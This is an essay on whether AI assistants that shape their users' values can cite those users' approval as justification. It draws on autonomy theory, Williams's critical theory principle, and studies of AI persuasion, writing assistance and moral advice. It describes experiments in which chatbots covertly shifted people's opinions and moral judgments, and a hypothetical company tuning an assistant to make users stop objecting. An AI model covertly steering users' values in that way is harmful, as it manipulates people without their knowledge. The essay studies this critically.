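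Christman's conditions give an odd result for people who are glad that someone overcame their resistance. A ten-year-old who fought every piano lesson may grow up to love music. The child paid attention to what was happening and resisted it, so on a strict reading the adult's love of music is not autonomous.

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Mele asks whether a person acquired their values in a way that bypassed their judgment. He imagines two equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day because of values she developed over the years. Beth prefers an easier life until the dean hires brainwashers to give her Ann's values. Beth is now as sincerely devoted to philosophy as Ann, but Mele thinks that only Ann's devotion is autonomous. Roughly, a value is not autonomous if the person acquired it in a way that bypassed their capacity to control their own mental life, can't in practice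 get rid of it, and did not arrange the bypassing themselves.

One objection is that upbringing fails this test too. Children acquire a religion, a sense of fairness and a horror of eating certain animals before they can assess any of them. If that disqualifies a value, almost nobody has autonomous values. Mele's defenders can reply that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's working capacity for judgment, whereas a small child has hardly any such capacity to bypass. People can also give up many of the values they grew up with, as they do when they leave a religion.

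If influence is wrong only when it bypasses an existing capacity, as this reply holds, then an assistant that shapes a three-year-old's values is less objectionable than one that shapes a thirty-year-old's. Most parents would say the opposite. A better condition might be that whoever influences a child must leave the child able to question that influence later. The violin teacher meets this condition by training the pupil's ear, while a cult that raises children in isolation does not. But the condition concerns what the influence does to people's judgment, and an assistant could meet it while still shaping the standards by which people judge the assistant.

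Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, argues that when people adapt their preferences to limited options, those preferences are less autonomous if injustice helped to shape them. This explains why oppressed people's consent to their situation does not always vindicate it. The argument might also apply to the message-reading assistant. If the company had no right to read the messages, its users' later indifference came partly from an injustice. But Enoch's test can't by itself show that anything is wrong with the loop, because it would first have to be shown on other grounds that reading the messages was unjust.

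### A power that produces its own approval

Bernard Williams's critical theory principle bears most directly on circularity. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Williams imagines a society where one group has more power than another. Both groups tell a story that justifies this, but the weaker group accepts it basically because of the stronger group's power. Williams concludes that this acceptance does not justify the arrangement, which is to that extent unjust. *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (Williams 2005) gives a shorter version: people's acceptance of a justification does not count if it was produced by the coercive power being justified.

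The shorter version is also more cautious, because it only rules out one justification. A government whose schools taught everyone to love it can't cite that love as proof of its right to rule, but it may have another claim, such as having ended a civil war.

Williams does not think that power spoils every belief it causes. Schools force children to learn arithmetic, and arithmetic is none the worse for it. To show what makes the political case different, Williams describes how people in the weaker group might come to doubt the story. Suppose that villagers believe their landlord's rule is just, and that they learned this from a schoolmaster whom the landlord appointed. They might reason as follows:

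1. We believe that the landlord's rule is just only because the schoolmaster taught us so.
2. The schoolmaster has the authority to teach this only if the landlord's rule is just.
3. The schoolmaster would probably believe it even if it were false, because the landlord pays him.
4. So his teaching gives us no reason to believe it.

The villagers can't say the same about arithmetic, because a schoolmaster has no obvious motive for teaching false sums and the lessons show pupils how to check them. Williams adds that the villagers should not just remain undecided about the landlord. Once they no longer accept the story, they can see that one man has power over them and benefits from it.

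The users of the message-reading assistant could follow much of this reasoning. They think it is fine for the company to read their messages, but perhaps only because they have lived with the assistant for five years. The company would say it was fine whether or not it was, because it earns money from the assistant. But the reasoning fails if the users have an independent way to check their view. For example, they might know that nobody has misused a message in that time, or that their friends still confide in them as much as before.

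Williams calls the principle sound but admits it is hard to decide when power has "produced" someone's acceptance. Most people's political opinions have several causes. The villagers' parents may also have praised the landlord, perhaps because he once lowered the rent in a bad year.

Ilaria Cozzaglio and Amanda Greene question the principle. Following the sociologist Max Weber, they hold that a government can be legitimate even if its power helps to produce its own acceptance, provided that it governs in line with its people's values and they see that it does. Their view makes the source of those values irrelevant, which is too generous to a government that first changes the values and then conforms to them. But Cozzaglio and Greene are right that few governments could pass a test that forbade them to influence what citizens believe.

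### Judges in their own case

The political theorist Enzo Rossi defends a version of the principle that concerns evidence. He argues that people who hold power are unreliable sources on why they should hold it. Similarly, a journal editor would be reckless to accept a referee's report written by the paper's own author, even though the author might be its best critic. In a patriarchal family, children's belief that "father knows best" is suspect if their father taught it to them, and they need a better reason to believe it even if it is true.

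Rossi's version doesn't require a prior view about whether the family is unjust, and researchers can apply it by tracing where a belief came from. Under apartheid, for instance, South African governments told stories about the origins of the country's peoples that historians and ethnographers could easily refute. Rossi expects this kind of distortion to be worse where power is more unequal. Rossi accepts that the approach therefore puts many institutions under suspicion, including states and families.

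The approach is less convincing where the powerful teach people something that others can check. Doctors teach patients to trust them, and doctors benefit from that trust. But patients can see whether they recover, and insurers keep their own records, so the trust doesn't depend only on what doctors teach.

Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, agrees that the principle is about how people form beliefs, and therefore denies that it reliably detects domination, which Williams wanted it to do. Suppose a ruler discriminates against a minority. The majority come to identify with him and accept his rule only for that reason. Because his power produced their acceptance, that acceptance doesn't count by Williams's principle, even though he used his power against the minority and did not coerce the majority.

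Aytac compares this with a police officer who arrests a violent man. A passer-by then feels safer, starts walking home late and becomes careless about other dangers. The officer's power has led the passer-by to a mistaken belief, but nobody would say that the officer coerced them. Aytac therefore adds the condition that people's acceptance fails to count only if the power that produced it was also exercised over them, directly or indirectly. A state that censors newspapers and then misleads their readers exercises power over the readers indirectly, because it withholds information from them.

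This is a good objection to treating the principle as a test for domination. It is much weaker against Rossi's version, because Aytac grants that the majority formed their belief badly, so their approval is still poor evidence that the ruler governs well. Rossi and Aytac can therefore agree about the facts of the case and disagree mainly about what makes a government illegitimate.

### Whether a developer has coercive power

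Williams was writing about states. For him, a state's subjects are the people it claims a right to coerce under its laws, and a company claims no such right over its customers. Aytac also limits the argument to state power. If the principle applies to AI developers at all, that is because they have a similar kind of power.

Aytac uses "coercion" narrowly, to mean violence, threats, and other ways of making an option too burdensome to choose. A company that offers an optional assistant has very little power of this kind. It has more if leaving means losing ten years of records, and more again if employers require the assistant. The users' friends never signed up, but they can keep their words away from the assistant only by not writing to anyone who uses it, and they may lose a good deal by doing that.

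Aytac also considers a broader sense, in which institutions coerce people by limiting their opportunities, for example by keeping them from hearing about alternatives. Aytac says this kind of domination requires an imbalance in which the powerful have something that others lack. An AI company could easily be in that position. It may have tested ten versions of the assistant and know which one made people stop objecting soonest, while its users don't know that there were ten. Publishing the tests would remove much of the imbalance, though the company would still influence its users' values.

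It is less clear that the model itself has coercive power. A chatbot can't fine anybody. An AI agent can do serious harm by closing accounts or rejecting loan applications, but it usually acts for an organisation, which then holds the power. A model may also resemble the ruler who shares his followers' bias. If it picked up an opinion from its training text and repeats it sincerely, so far as a model can be sincere, it is not withholding anything from its users.

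The original principle therefore applies only loosely to most developers, though it applies better as their products become harder to refuse. It would apply exactly to a government that used an assistant to explain its policies to citizens and then cited their satisfaction. Rossi's version applies more readily to companies, because a company that profits from its users' indifference to privacy is a poor judge of whether they should be indifferent, even if it has never threatened anyone.

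### Whether people would keep the value

In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams also suggests the simpler question of whether people would give up the belief if they properly understood how they came to hold it. Christman proposed a similar condition in 2009, that a trait is a person's own if they could reflect on it repeatedly, in varied circumstances and knowing its history, without feeling alienated from it. They must also be able to fit the trait into an acceptable story of their life, and nothing may distort their reflection.

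The reluctant piano pupil passes the test easily, having grown into an adult who remembers the lessons and is glad of them. The test also identifies values that people hold only because they don't know where they got them. Suppose a man looks down on people who rent their homes, then learns that he got this attitude from years of mortgage advertisements. He may well drop it, because it now seems like somebody else's opinion.

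Few people know themselves well enough to carry out the test, and Christman acknowledges in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* that accounts of this kind seem to assume more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. Hardly anyone could explain why they care about privacy as much as they do, and after five years of small influences, the company might not be able to explain it either.

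People can also disown a trait that is thoroughly theirs. Killmister, in *The Woody Allen Puzzle*, argues that every theory defining autonomy by endorsement has difficulty with some kinds of people. Someone who has loved gossip since childhood may be ashamed of that love, but the shame doesn't mean that anyone instilled it.

For AI, false passes are a bigger worry. Nearly all the patients with the pre-ticked medical forms kept their answers after learning about the trick, so they passed the endorsement test, at least roughly, whichever answer the researchers had ticked. People can therefore pass the test with either of two opposite choices, even when a tick on a form led them to it.

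### The regress

People need some standard for deciding whether to keep a value, and whatever changed the value may also have shaped the standard. Suppose a user learns that the assistant made her indifferent to being read. She decides to stay indifferent because she thinks openness matters more than secrecy, but she may have got that view from the assistant too. She then checks that view against another belief, that people with nothing to hide are easier to live with, and has to ask where that belief came from.

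According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories that require people to endorse their own desires face a standard objection. If oppression or manipulation can taint a desire, it can also taint the judgment that approves of the desire. Another judgment would then have to check that one, and so on without end. Defenders usually respond by also requiring that nothing distort the person's reflection and that it have the right kind of causal history.

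That stops the regress by relying mostly on the history test. The result of that test depends on what the person would have resisted, which depends on the standards they had at the time. A woman who had grown up with AI assistants might never have resisted, because by her standards she had no reason to.

Williams argues that almost any belief will pass if people assess it by everything else they currently believe, while assessing it from an outsider's standpoint shows only that the outsider disagrees with them. Williams's compromise is to imagine people starting from their present beliefs and criticising them gradually, with one question leading to the next. Williams adds that in real societies such criticism often begins with outside influence.

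This is plausible, and it means that the endorsement test depends on there being people whose values the assistant hasn't shaped. Our user might begin to question her indifference when a cousin who has never used the assistant refuses to write to her about a divorce. The cousin's standards may be no better than hers, but they were formed differently, so it would be a coincidence if both women had gone wrong in the same way.

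### A broadcaster, a newspaper and an assistant

The tests are easier to compare when applied to the same three cases. In the first, a government runs the only television channel in the country, censors its critics, and teaches viewers that order matters more than free speech. It then cites their approval as proof of its right to rule. In the second, a commercial newspaper in another country, with several competitors, spends years praising home ownership, and its readers come to care more about owning a home. The third is the assistant that reads private messages, assuming that the company is honest, lets users switch the reading off, and cites the five-year rating in its defence.

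| Test | State broadcaster | Commercial newspaper | Message-reading assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could people slow, stop or redirect the change? | Hardly: they can turn the television off but can't hear the other side | Yes: they can buy another paper | Only if they notice the change and can leave cheaply |
| Does the value have an acceptable history? | No, if censorship prevented people from reflecting | Usually | Doubtful for the early objectors, who might have resisted becoming indifferent |
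| Does a power cite approval that it produced? | Yes | Not in any serious way | Yes by Rossi's version; by Williams's, only if the company's power is coercive |
| Would people keep the value if they knew its source? | Many probably would | Probably | Unclear |

The newspaper's influence is unobjectionable by every test, and most people think so too. Its campaign for home ownership may annoy renters, but its readers can see what it is doing and have other papers to read. If the owner bought all the competing papers, the newspaper's test results would begin to look more like the broadcaster's.

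The broadcaster case shows a weakness in the endorsement test. Loyal viewers who learned that the government had trained them to value order might well approve of the training. People are more likely to pass the test the more completely a power has shaped them, so the test is least reliable when people most need it. The other tests do better here because they don't rely on what the viewers now think.

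The assistant gets mixed results even though its company is honest and users can switch off the reading. Having that switch doesn't necessarily give them control over how the reading changes their idea of privacy. Someone who becomes slightly less private each month might never think it worth turning the feature off. The company could help by asking users each year what they would mind a stranger knowing, and showing them their earlier answers.

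We can also imagine an arrangement with none of the faults the tests detect. The company publishes its experiments, and users see how their attitudes are changing. They can leave without losing anything, and they would keep their new values after learning where those values came from. The company never cites users' approval to justify itself. The loop remains, but the arrangement passes all four tests, so none of them shows a fault in the loop itself.

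Williams's principle comes closest, because circularity is part of the fault it identifies. The cult wrongs Elsa whether or not anyone asks her opinion of it. By contrast, the government with the single channel commits the wrong Williams identifies only because it cites an approval that it produced. But circularity is not enough. There must also be unequal power, and somebody must use the approval to justify it.

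Those further conditions may often hold in AI development. When a developer justifies a system by saying that it matches people's values, the system may have partly shaped those values if it is popular enough. The developer could then look for a better defence, such as the judgment of people who have never used the system, without trying to stop the system and people's values from shaping each other.

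A critic could still argue that the loop is objectionable in itself because people should judge an AI system only by standards that no AI has influenced. But the critic would have to explain why standards shaped by parents, schools and newspapers are acceptable when standards shaped by an AI system are not, and none of the four tests explains this difference.

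## The scale of influence by a few AI systems

A few similar AI systems reach a very large share of people, so there may soon be too few people outside their influence to notice if it is going wrong. This argument from scale doesn't rest on numbers alone, since billions of people have read some of the Bible and nobody thinks a book becomes objectionable because it sells more copies.

Outsiders matter because, without them, a reviewer can hardly tell how many users would approve of an assistant that was bad for them.

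The forum post *AI models inherently alter "human values"* makes a stronger objection. It accepts that friends and relatives also reshape each other's values, but warns that a model can speak for courts and companies, and draw on the prestige of science, until people can no longer question it. That seems too pessimistic while people with different experience can still answer the model. Both objections are to losing a check on the loop rather than to the loop itself. An assistant with a single user would shape that user's values and learn from them in the same way, but nobody could object to its scale.

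### How many people and how few systems

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI发布多个新品，ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿* (三易生活, 2026). A month later, Alphabet said Google's Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier.

*Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) also includes the research company Comscore's estimates of how Americans divide their prompts among seven assistants. ChatGPT's share fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore did not disclose its sample size or margin of error. If the estimates are roughly right, two companies received 80% of the prompts in June, compared with 87% in January.

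About one person in seven worldwide uses ChatGPT in a given week. National television reached a larger share of its country's population. The BBC ran Britain's only television channel until 1955, and in the 1970s three American networks had about 90% of the evening audience at a time when almost every American home had a television.

Most of an American broadcast network's audience lived in one country, so a foreign visitor who had never seen its quiz shows could still ask how they had affected Americans. ChatGPT and Gemini have users in most of the world, which makes foreigners less useful as a comparison. The largest exception is mainland China, where neither OpenAI nor Google offers its chatbot.

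### What shared influence does to a thousand judgments

Suppose 1,000 people score an assistant from 0 to 100 for how good it is for its users, and each score is typically wrong by about 10 points. If their mistakes are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the average is typically wrong by only 0.3 points. If the assistant has shifted everyone's judgment in the same direction, that shift remains in the average however many people take part.

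Statisticians express the loss as an effective number of independent judges. For N judges whose errors have a correlation of r between any two of them, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)r}$$

The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each judge's error has variance σ² and the errors are independent, the average of N judgments has variance σ²/N. If the errors have correlation r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (N−1)r. The effective number is the number of independent judges whose average would have that larger variance.

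| Correlation between errors | Effective judges among 1,000 | Effective judges among 1,000,000 | Typical error of the average for 1,000 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.3 points |
| 0.001 | 500 | 999 | 0.4 points |
| 0.01 | 91 | 100 | 1.0 points |
| 0.05 | 20 | 20 | 2.3 points |

Even a small correlation, r, means that asking more people soon stops helping, because the effective number of people can never be much larger than 1/r. A little influence is enough to produce a correlation of 0.05. If the correlation comes from a single mistake that everyone shares, on top of their individual ones, the shared mistake need only be about 2.2 points.

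The formula assumes that all judges are equally reliable, that every pair is equally correlated and that each judgment counts equally. Real populations are less uniform. For example, two people who use the same assistant every day probably share more errors with each other than either does with a neighbour who uses none.

More importantly, r is the correlation between people's errors, not between their opinions. An assistant that taught a million people to recognise a forged invoice would make their judgments both more alike and more accurate. So a critic needs evidence that an influence is misleading people, as well as evidence that they share it. The first kind is harder to get for values than for invoices, because people disagree about what would count as a mistake.

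Checking whether people still disagree also can't reveal a shared mistake, because everyone in a society can drift in the same direction and still disagree as much as before. If everyone's score rises by two points, for example, the differences between scores stay the same. Something similar may have happened when Rahman and colleagues asked 150 people to talk through a dilemma with a chatbot. On average, the participants' priorities moved in the same direction, but the researchers detected no convergence in how participants ranked their values or in the advice they gave.

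### Whether an assistant's slant moves its users

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) provides early evidence that a slanted writing assistant can shift people's attitudes. More than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those given the slanted assistant were twice as likely to write in agreement with it, and most did not notice its bias, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023). The researchers found a similar effect on a second topic.

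Mor Naaman, who worked on that experiment, and other researchers published a larger study in March 2026. In the study, described in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, more than 2,500 people wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some got suggestions from an autocomplete tool that was deliberately slanted. If someone typed "In my view", the tool might suggest finishing the sentence with a call for a ban.

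People who had used the slanted tool ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a scale from 1 to 5. Even those who accepted none of its suggestions, and so wrote every word themselves, moved closer. The effect therefore can't come only from people inferring their views from what they had just written. About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. A disclaimer like ChatGPT's, which tells users that it can make mistakes, did not protect them.

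A more pointed warning may do better. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a chatbot argued with 2,144 people about their misconceptions. Telling them beforehand that it was politically biased reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by 23% to 28%. Most of the effect remained, and the warning did harm here because it left people more attached to false beliefs.

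These experiments are good evidence that a slanted assistant can shift its users' opinions. They are weaker evidence about values and don't show the effects of years of use. Researchers also chose the slant in the two writing experiments. If one company's assistant opposed the death penalty and its rival's supported it, a country that used both might end up with the same average opinion as before. Naaman points out that moving 20,000 people in Pennsylvania could decide an election. That would be a serious harm, but campaigners and foreign governments have tried to sway elections by other means.

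### Whether rival systems push the same way

Competition helps only if competing systems make different mistakes. Ten newspapers are little better than one if they all print the same agency report.

The best evidence on this concerns how assistants change what people write. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 British adults wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced another version, which the writers could edit until it reflected their opinion. They edited the AI version only 23% of the time, and in 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph. About 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing how they were written.

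The AI versions made their writers seem more confident (by 7.8 points on a 100-point scale), more optimistic (by 9.6) and more extreme (by 4.5). The writers also seemed more alike on most measures. All three models shifted the ratings significantly in the same direction on 18 of the 20 scales, and they never shifted them significantly in opposite directions. One of the models came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights (the numbers needed to run a copy), so neither a foreign rival nor open weights provided an opposing influence here.

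Röttger and colleagues measured how writers appeared to other people, which may be quite different from what the writers cared about. Still, people often learn what their neighbours think by reading what they write. If half the letters to a local newspaper came through an assistant, readers might think the townspeople were more cheerful and confident than they really were. Warnings didn't help in this study either, as writers who read that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme were no more likely to edit or reject the text.

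Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found the same lack of variety in editing. They asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The students' own revisions had been small and went in many directions, whereas all three models made larger changes in a common direction. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for these cars because their benefits did not outweigh their drawbacks. Anthropic's model, asked only to correct the grammar, changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

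In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, too, people's values shifted on average in almost the same direction after talking to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Psychologists arrange related values on a circle, and the average shifts for the three models pointed within about ten degrees of each other on it. However, the researchers had given all three models the same instructions, and the models might differ more in ordinary use, where each company adds its own.

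AI systems differ on politics. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reports that most larger models lean slightly left, but that even models from the same family vary. A single model may lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights. Rival systems may therefore provide variety mainly on questions that people already argue about. A shared tendency to sound confident, or to give ambition a little more weight, is easier to miss, so a competitor is less likely to promise the opposite.

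Releasing model weights could eventually help more than it did in Röttger and colleagues' study. A church or a trade union could retrain an open model on its own writings, which no viewer could do with a television network. But most people use the models large companies offer, and a retrained model may keep tendencies from its original training that nobody thought to remove.

### Whether AI could widen people's views

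A teenager in a small religious town may hear more opinions from a chatbot in one evening than from their family in a year. For that teenager, the few AI systems increase the variety of views, even if they reduce it worldwide.

Designers could also make assistants less uniform. Ghosh and colleagues propose showing several characters side by side, each with a different outlook, instead of one voice giving a finished answer. Someone deciding whether to let an assistant read private messages might hear from a busy salesman who would love it and a divorced woman who would be horrified. This seems worth trying, but researchers have mostly tested such ideas with automated measures or expert ratings. The same model would also usually write all the characters, so its own outlook could limit how much they disagree.

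The same system could also influence each person differently. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a writing assistant identical for everyone draws writers toward one style, while one that adapts to each writer can keep their styles different. An adaptive assistant raises other worries, because nobody else can see how it influences each user.

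The evidence on actual users is ambiguous. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write essays on whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use a chatbot. Neutral essays were nearly 70% more common among those who relied on it heavily. These users may have come to appreciate both sides, or they may have accepted a cautious text because the chatbot offered it. They had also chosen to rely on it, so they might have had weaker opinions to begin with. They were more likely to complain that the essay wasn't in their own voice, which makes it less likely that they had come to appreciate both sides.

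### Churches, schools and three networks

Sceptics can fairly say that AI's reach within a country has precedents. In 1300, almost every village in western Europe had a parish church that taught much the same doctrine, and modern states put nearly all children through a common syllabus for ten years or more. Both have taken up more of people's lives than a chatbot does now.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that no earlier influence was so widespread, but it does little to defend AI's influence. Few historians would take a medieval villager's approval of the Church as good evidence that it served villagers well, because the villager had seen no alternative. The milder precedents look better partly because people had more to compare them with. Schoolchildren went home to grandparents who had left school at twelve, and viewers of the three networks also read local newspapers and listened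 to preachers who disapproved of television.

People can criticize an institution from inside it, which is a more awkward fact for critics of AI. Martin Luther was a friar, and the Church had formed him about as thoroughly as an institution can form anyone, yet its total reach did not prevent him from turning against it. But he could appeal to the Bible, which was much older than the practices he attacked, so he had a standard from outside the Church of his day.

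Old records could do the same for people who have grown up with AI. Abdulhai and colleagues could see how the models changed student essays because they had essays from 2021. Such records will become more valuable, but researchers can't ask them new questions, which was Socrates' complaint about writing. Researchers can learn from the essays what students thought of self-driving cars, but they can't learn what those students would have thought of an assistant that drafts messages to their friends.

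### How many outsiders are enough

Researchers need only a small number of outsiders to detect a shared mistake. In the earlier example, individual scores were wrong by about 10 points and the shared mistake was 2.2 points. About 160 uninfluenced people would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting it, whether the assistant had a million users or a billion. If 99% of humanity used AI, more than 80 million people would still not be using it.

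That calculation assumes that the outsiders are otherwise like the users, which becomes less likely as they become rarer. People who still avoid AI when almost everyone else uses it will often be very poor, very old or opposed to it on principle, and any of these could explain why their values differ. Researchers were able to estimate television's effects in Brazil and Italy by comparing places that got a signal early with similar places that got it later. They can't make that comparison for an assistant that becomes available across most of the world on the same day. They could pay people to give up AI for a month, but those people would keep any values they had already picked up from it.

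AI systems may also influence people who don't use them, through people who do. Communications of the ACM's *Role Reversals* describes an analysis of 740,000 hours of YouTube talks and other recordings from before and after ChatGPT's release. After the release, speakers made more use of words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", even on religious podcasts. Vocabulary is very different from values, and some of these speakers probably used ChatGPT themselves. But someone who has never used an AI assistant may still receive letters drafted with one, from friends whose idea of a good letter has changed through using it.

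Detecting a change is also easier than persuading people to reverse it. A survey of 160 people might show that users have stopped caring about something, but a group that small couldn't win an election or keep a newspaper in business. If nearly everyone lets an assistant read their messages, someone who refuses may seem eccentric even if their reasons are good.

Scale is therefore best understood as a threshold. Below it, each new user increases AI's influence, but people who haven't been influenced can still check it. Above it, comparison with uninfluenced people no longer works, and people's approval becomes much weaker evidence. AI that crossed the threshold would differ in kind from a newspaper, but not from the medieval Church or a state's only broadcaster, which could cross it within their own territory. AI would go further than either if the same few systems crossed it in nearly every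 country at once, leaving almost no uninfluenced foreigners to compare with.

Six in seven people don't use ChatGPT in a given week, so the world as a whole still has enough non-users to compare with users. Particular groups may be much closer to having too few. A university that wanted to know how assistants had affected its students' values might already have trouble finding enough similar students who don't use them.

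## Influence fitted to one person in private

When a newspaper praises home ownership, every reader gets the same article. An assistant can present home ownership to one user as security for their children and to another as an escape from a bad landlord. Critics often call this influence "personal", but they may mean any of three things: the assistant fits its message to the user, it replies to what the user says, or nobody else sees the conversation.

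These features support different objections. An assistant that fits its message to a person might exploit a weakness, such as loneliness, that has nothing to do with whether the message is true. One that replies can answer every doubt as it comes up and never gets tired, so the person may give in even when they aren't wrong. If the exchange is private, nobody else can point out what is wrong with it. The features also occur separately. A lawyer's letter is tailored to its reader but doesn't allow a back-and-forth, and a radio phone-in host replies to callers in public.

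### What a well-known percentage counts

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people take part in 600 short debates on questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person faced either another participant or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and politics. Everyone rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

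The best-known result is that GPT-4 with these details was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. Scimex's *Could ChatGPT be more persuasive than people?* turned this into "64% more persuasive", which is wrong. Nor did GPT-4 win 64.4% of its debates. Salvi and colleagues estimated that the odds of ending up closer to the opponent's view were 81.2% higher for people who faced GPT-4 with their details than for people who faced a human without them. Converting those odds into a probability gives

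$$\frac{1.812}{1 + 1.812} \approx 0.644$$

If we compare one debate of each kind and exclude ties, GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent about 64% of the time. Evenly matched opponents would each score 50%.

This comparison changes two things at once, since one opponent is a machine with personal details and the other is a human without them. Comparing GPT-4 with the details to GPT-4 without them isolates the effect of tailoring. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) traced that result to a calculation error. The details raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a margin of error from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase, so they may have helped a great deal or not at all. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still gives the 81.2% as the effect of personalization.

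### Profiles and conversations

In 2024 it was reasonable to think that tailoring was AI's main advantage in persuasion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of early research, concluded from a preliminary version of the debate experiment that personalization had been crucial. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found that messages ChatGPT tailored to people's psychological profiles influenced them more than generic ones. In Thomas Costello and colleagues' experiment, which weakened belief in conspiracy theories, GPT-4 Turbo had three exchanges with each person about a theory that person believed. It both tailored its arguments and replied to what the person said, so the result can't show which mattered.

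A much larger study measured the effect of personalization separately. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. They tried several ways of personalizing the arguments, including giving the model the person's opinion and reasons for holding it. On average, personalization shifted people's opinions by an extra 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than one point.

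Conversation made a bigger difference. GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) further by talking to them than by showing them a 200-word message it had written. For GPT-4.5, the increase was 52%. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed 36% to 42% of the original effect.

This suggests that responding to what someone says matters more than having their profile, but the two are hard to separate completely. Someone who tells a chatbot they are worried about the rent gives it a personal detail to respond to, so every conversation is tailored to some extent. That may also be why profiles made more difference in the study by Matz and colleagues, where readers could not supply such details themselves.

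The conversations also lasted nine minutes on average, much longer than it takes to read 200 words, so people may simply have seen more arguments. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for this. AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, did. But the debaters took a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

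The AI's main advantage therefore seems to be how much it can say, rather than any special insight into the listener. This is still concerning. When told to rely on information, one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, too many for anyone to check in nine minutes. The 2025 study also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate.

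### Moral judgments

Most of these experiments measured opinions about policy, but Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured moral judgments in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who did poor work. Participants discussed four cases with a chatbot that was secretly trying to change their judgment and four with a neutral one.

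If someone had rated an act above 5, the persuasive chatbot argued for leniency, and the average rating for these acts fell from 7.5 to 7.0, then to 6.8 two weeks later. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness, and the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, then to 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the neutral cases hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots equally likable and convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that participants didn't notice the persuasion.

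One weakness of the experiment is that people who give an extreme rating often give a more moderate one the next time, whatever happens in between. Because the chatbot always pushed toward the middle, this shift would look like persuasion. The neutral cases can't rule this out, since their average rating began near the middle. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded this explanation, but only 47 people took part in the follow-up, so the result needs repeating. Someone who now rates the manager's favouritism 6.8 instead of 7.5 has not stopped valuing fairness, and the chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish anyone.

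It also matters how people come to change their minds. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) distinguish deferring to an adviser from weighing the adviser's reasons. In one of their dilemmas, someone has promised to sell an uncle a laptop for $200 and then finds a buyer who will pay $300. Participants who read selfish advice gave more selfish answers than those who read generous advice, and it made no difference whether the researchers attributed the advice to ChatGPT or to a philosopher.

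In a second experiment, some participants first used an adviser designed to give useless advice. For example, it told one participant to hold daily interpretive dance sessions to deal with lazy teammates. These participants still followed its later advice about as much as people whose adviser had been sensible. In a third experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive.

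*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that the advice influenced people even when it came without reasons. But in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), recommendations with reasoning influenced people about as much as social pressure from other humans did, and unexplained ones had less effect. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), more than 30% of participants reversed a judgment about a moral dilemma after reading an AI's counterarguments. So people probably both defer to AI and respond to its reasons, and nobody yet knows how much of its moral influence is deference.

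### Five days of advice

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people talk with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot retained information from the earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire about the user, and a third's had no information about the user.

Over the week, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and to find it more competent and useful. Personalization made no significant difference to any of this. At first it made people less willing to take the advice, perhaps because they were unsettled that a chatbot they had just met already had so much information about them.

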